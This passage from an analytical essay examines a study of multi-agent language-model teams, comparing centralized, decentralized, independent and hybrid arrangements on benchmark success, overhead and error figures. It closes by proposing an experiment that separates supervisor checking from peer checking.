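In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator divided the task among workers, collected their results over several rounds and combined them. In a decentralized team, all the agents exchanged messages until they agreed. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on total steps. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, on five of the benchmarks. Some of the figures for independent teams come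 from rounded percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |

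Decentralized teams did better than centralized ones on three of these benchmarks and worse on two. Averaged over all five, decentralized teams succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 47% for centralized teams, 39% for independent teams and 48% for a single agent. The gap between decentralized and centralized teams is small, and on software repairs each average is based on only 20 problems per model. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, centralized teams succeeded 28% of the time, independent teams 35% and single agents 34%.

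Centralized and decentralized teams also have similar overhead. Kim and colleagues put it at 285% of the single agent's effort for centralized teams, 263% for decentralized ones and 58% for independent ones. They describe this figure as a count of messages in one place and as extra tokens for the same performance in another, so it is only a rough guide to monetary cost.

Hybrid teams, which had an orchestrator and also let workers talk to one another, had an overhead of 515%. They did slightly worse than centralized teams on financial analysis (60% against 63%), about the same on office tasks and software repairs, and better on PlanCraft (35% against 28%). Letting workers talk to one another therefore almost doubled the overhead and helped little, except on PlanCraft, where a single agent beat every team. The experiment does not show that monitoring was what the peers and the orchestrator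 had in common, so this result may not be an example of Gershkov and Winter's finding that one kind of monitoring can replace the other.

### What the error figures mean

The best-known figures from the study seem to favour a supervisor. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams and 4.4 for centralized teams, compared with 1 for a single agent. They attribute the low figure for centralized teams to the orchestrator, which can intercept errors before combining the results.

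Kim and colleagues estimate these factors from the tokens in each run's record, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factors can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed in 53% of cases and no team could have failed 17 times as often. When Kim and colleagues compare failure rates directly, the factors lie between about 1.1 and 1.3. For example, independent teams failed 63% of the time, 1.18 times as often as single agents. In their statistical model of success, the token-based factor had no significant effect once they accounted for the other measures of coordination.

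*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets the same two figures, 17.2 and 4.4, beside a theorem about a central hub that checks its workers. Suppose each of n agents makes an error in its own subtask with probability p, the hub catches each error with probability d, and one surviving error ruins the result. The team then fails with probability

1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]ⁿ.

A team of four unchecked agents that each err 10% of the time fails 34% of the time, 3.4 times as often as one agent with one subtask. In this model the ratio cannot exceed the number of agents, so a factor of 17.2 for a team of four can't be the quantity in the theorem. If 17.2 and 4.4 were both failure rates, their ratio would imply that the hub catches 74% of errors, and the team would then fail only 10% of the time.

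The formula doesn't depend on who does the checking. Four agents in a ring, each checking one colleague's subtask and catching 74% of errors, would fail as rarely as a team with a hub. A supervisor is better than peers in this model only if it has a higher d or costs less.

### Planning mixed with supervision

An orchestrator plans the work as well as checking it, and Kim and colleagues' examples suggest that the planning mattered more. On a financial question, one worker analysed regulatory news, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. Careful checking couldn't have fixed the plan for a PlanCraft task that a single agent could finish in three steps. The orchestrator had one worker look up a recipe that was instantly available, another check an inventory that everyone could see, and a third do the crafting.

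The financial benchmark also roughly suggests that checking contributed little. Centralized teams scored 28 percentage points higher than a single agent. Independent teams, which had no orchestrator and no discussion, scored 20 points higher, about seven tenths of that gain. The remaining eight points could come from better division of the work, checking, or the extra rounds of messages. The benefit of an orchestrator also varied between models, with scores rising by 70% for OpenAI's models, 128% for Anthropic's and 164% for Google's.

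Kim and colleagues measured coordination in some detail and error checking indirectly. They didn't measure effort in the economic sense, because no agent lost anything by working or was rewarded for doing its share. Their results therefore can't show whether a supervisor deters shirking better than peers do. Their coordination measures also added little to their predictions. A statistical model using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in results not used to fit it, while the full model explained 37.3%.

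Their more useful advice is about whether to have a team at all. They found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's problems. The same question comes first in Ray's model, where a supervisor is worth having only if it makes a larger team manageable.

### A cleaner test

To compare supervision with mutual monitoring, a researcher would have to remove the planning. For the clinic, this means giving every team the same plan, with the five modules and their connections already set. In one set of runs, a sixth agent would check each module once. In another, each of the five agents would check the next agent's module, in a ring. In a third, nobody would check, and the five agents could spend the spare tokens on their own modules. All three sets would use the same model, task and total number of tokens, and the first two would also have the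 same number of checks and the same checking instructions.

The supervisor would still have read all five modules, while each peer would know its own module well and one other slightly. A fourth set of runs, in which five fresh agents each checked one module, would help separate the benefit of having read every module from the benefit of a dedicated checker. Mixing model families in one arrangement but not the other would spoil the comparison, because copies of one model provide less independent evidence than the same number of models from different families.

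The researcher could separate effort from error checking by saving each module just before its check and telling only some agents that a check was coming. If those agents ran more tests than the others before the check, expecting it had increased their effort. Any improvement after the check would be error correction, which can happen even if no agent responds to incentives. The researcher could also plant faults in some modules and leave others clean, to measure how many errors each kind of checker caught and how often it raised a false alarm.

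One clinic project would not be enough to show which arrangement works better. In Lyu and colleagues' results, identical runs differed by about seven points on average. If the clinic runs vary as much and their scores are roughly normally distributed, the researcher would need about 77 runs of each arrangement to estimate the difference between two of them with a standard error of one point. Even then, the two-point gap between the centralized and decentralized averages in Kim and colleagues' results would be barely detectable.
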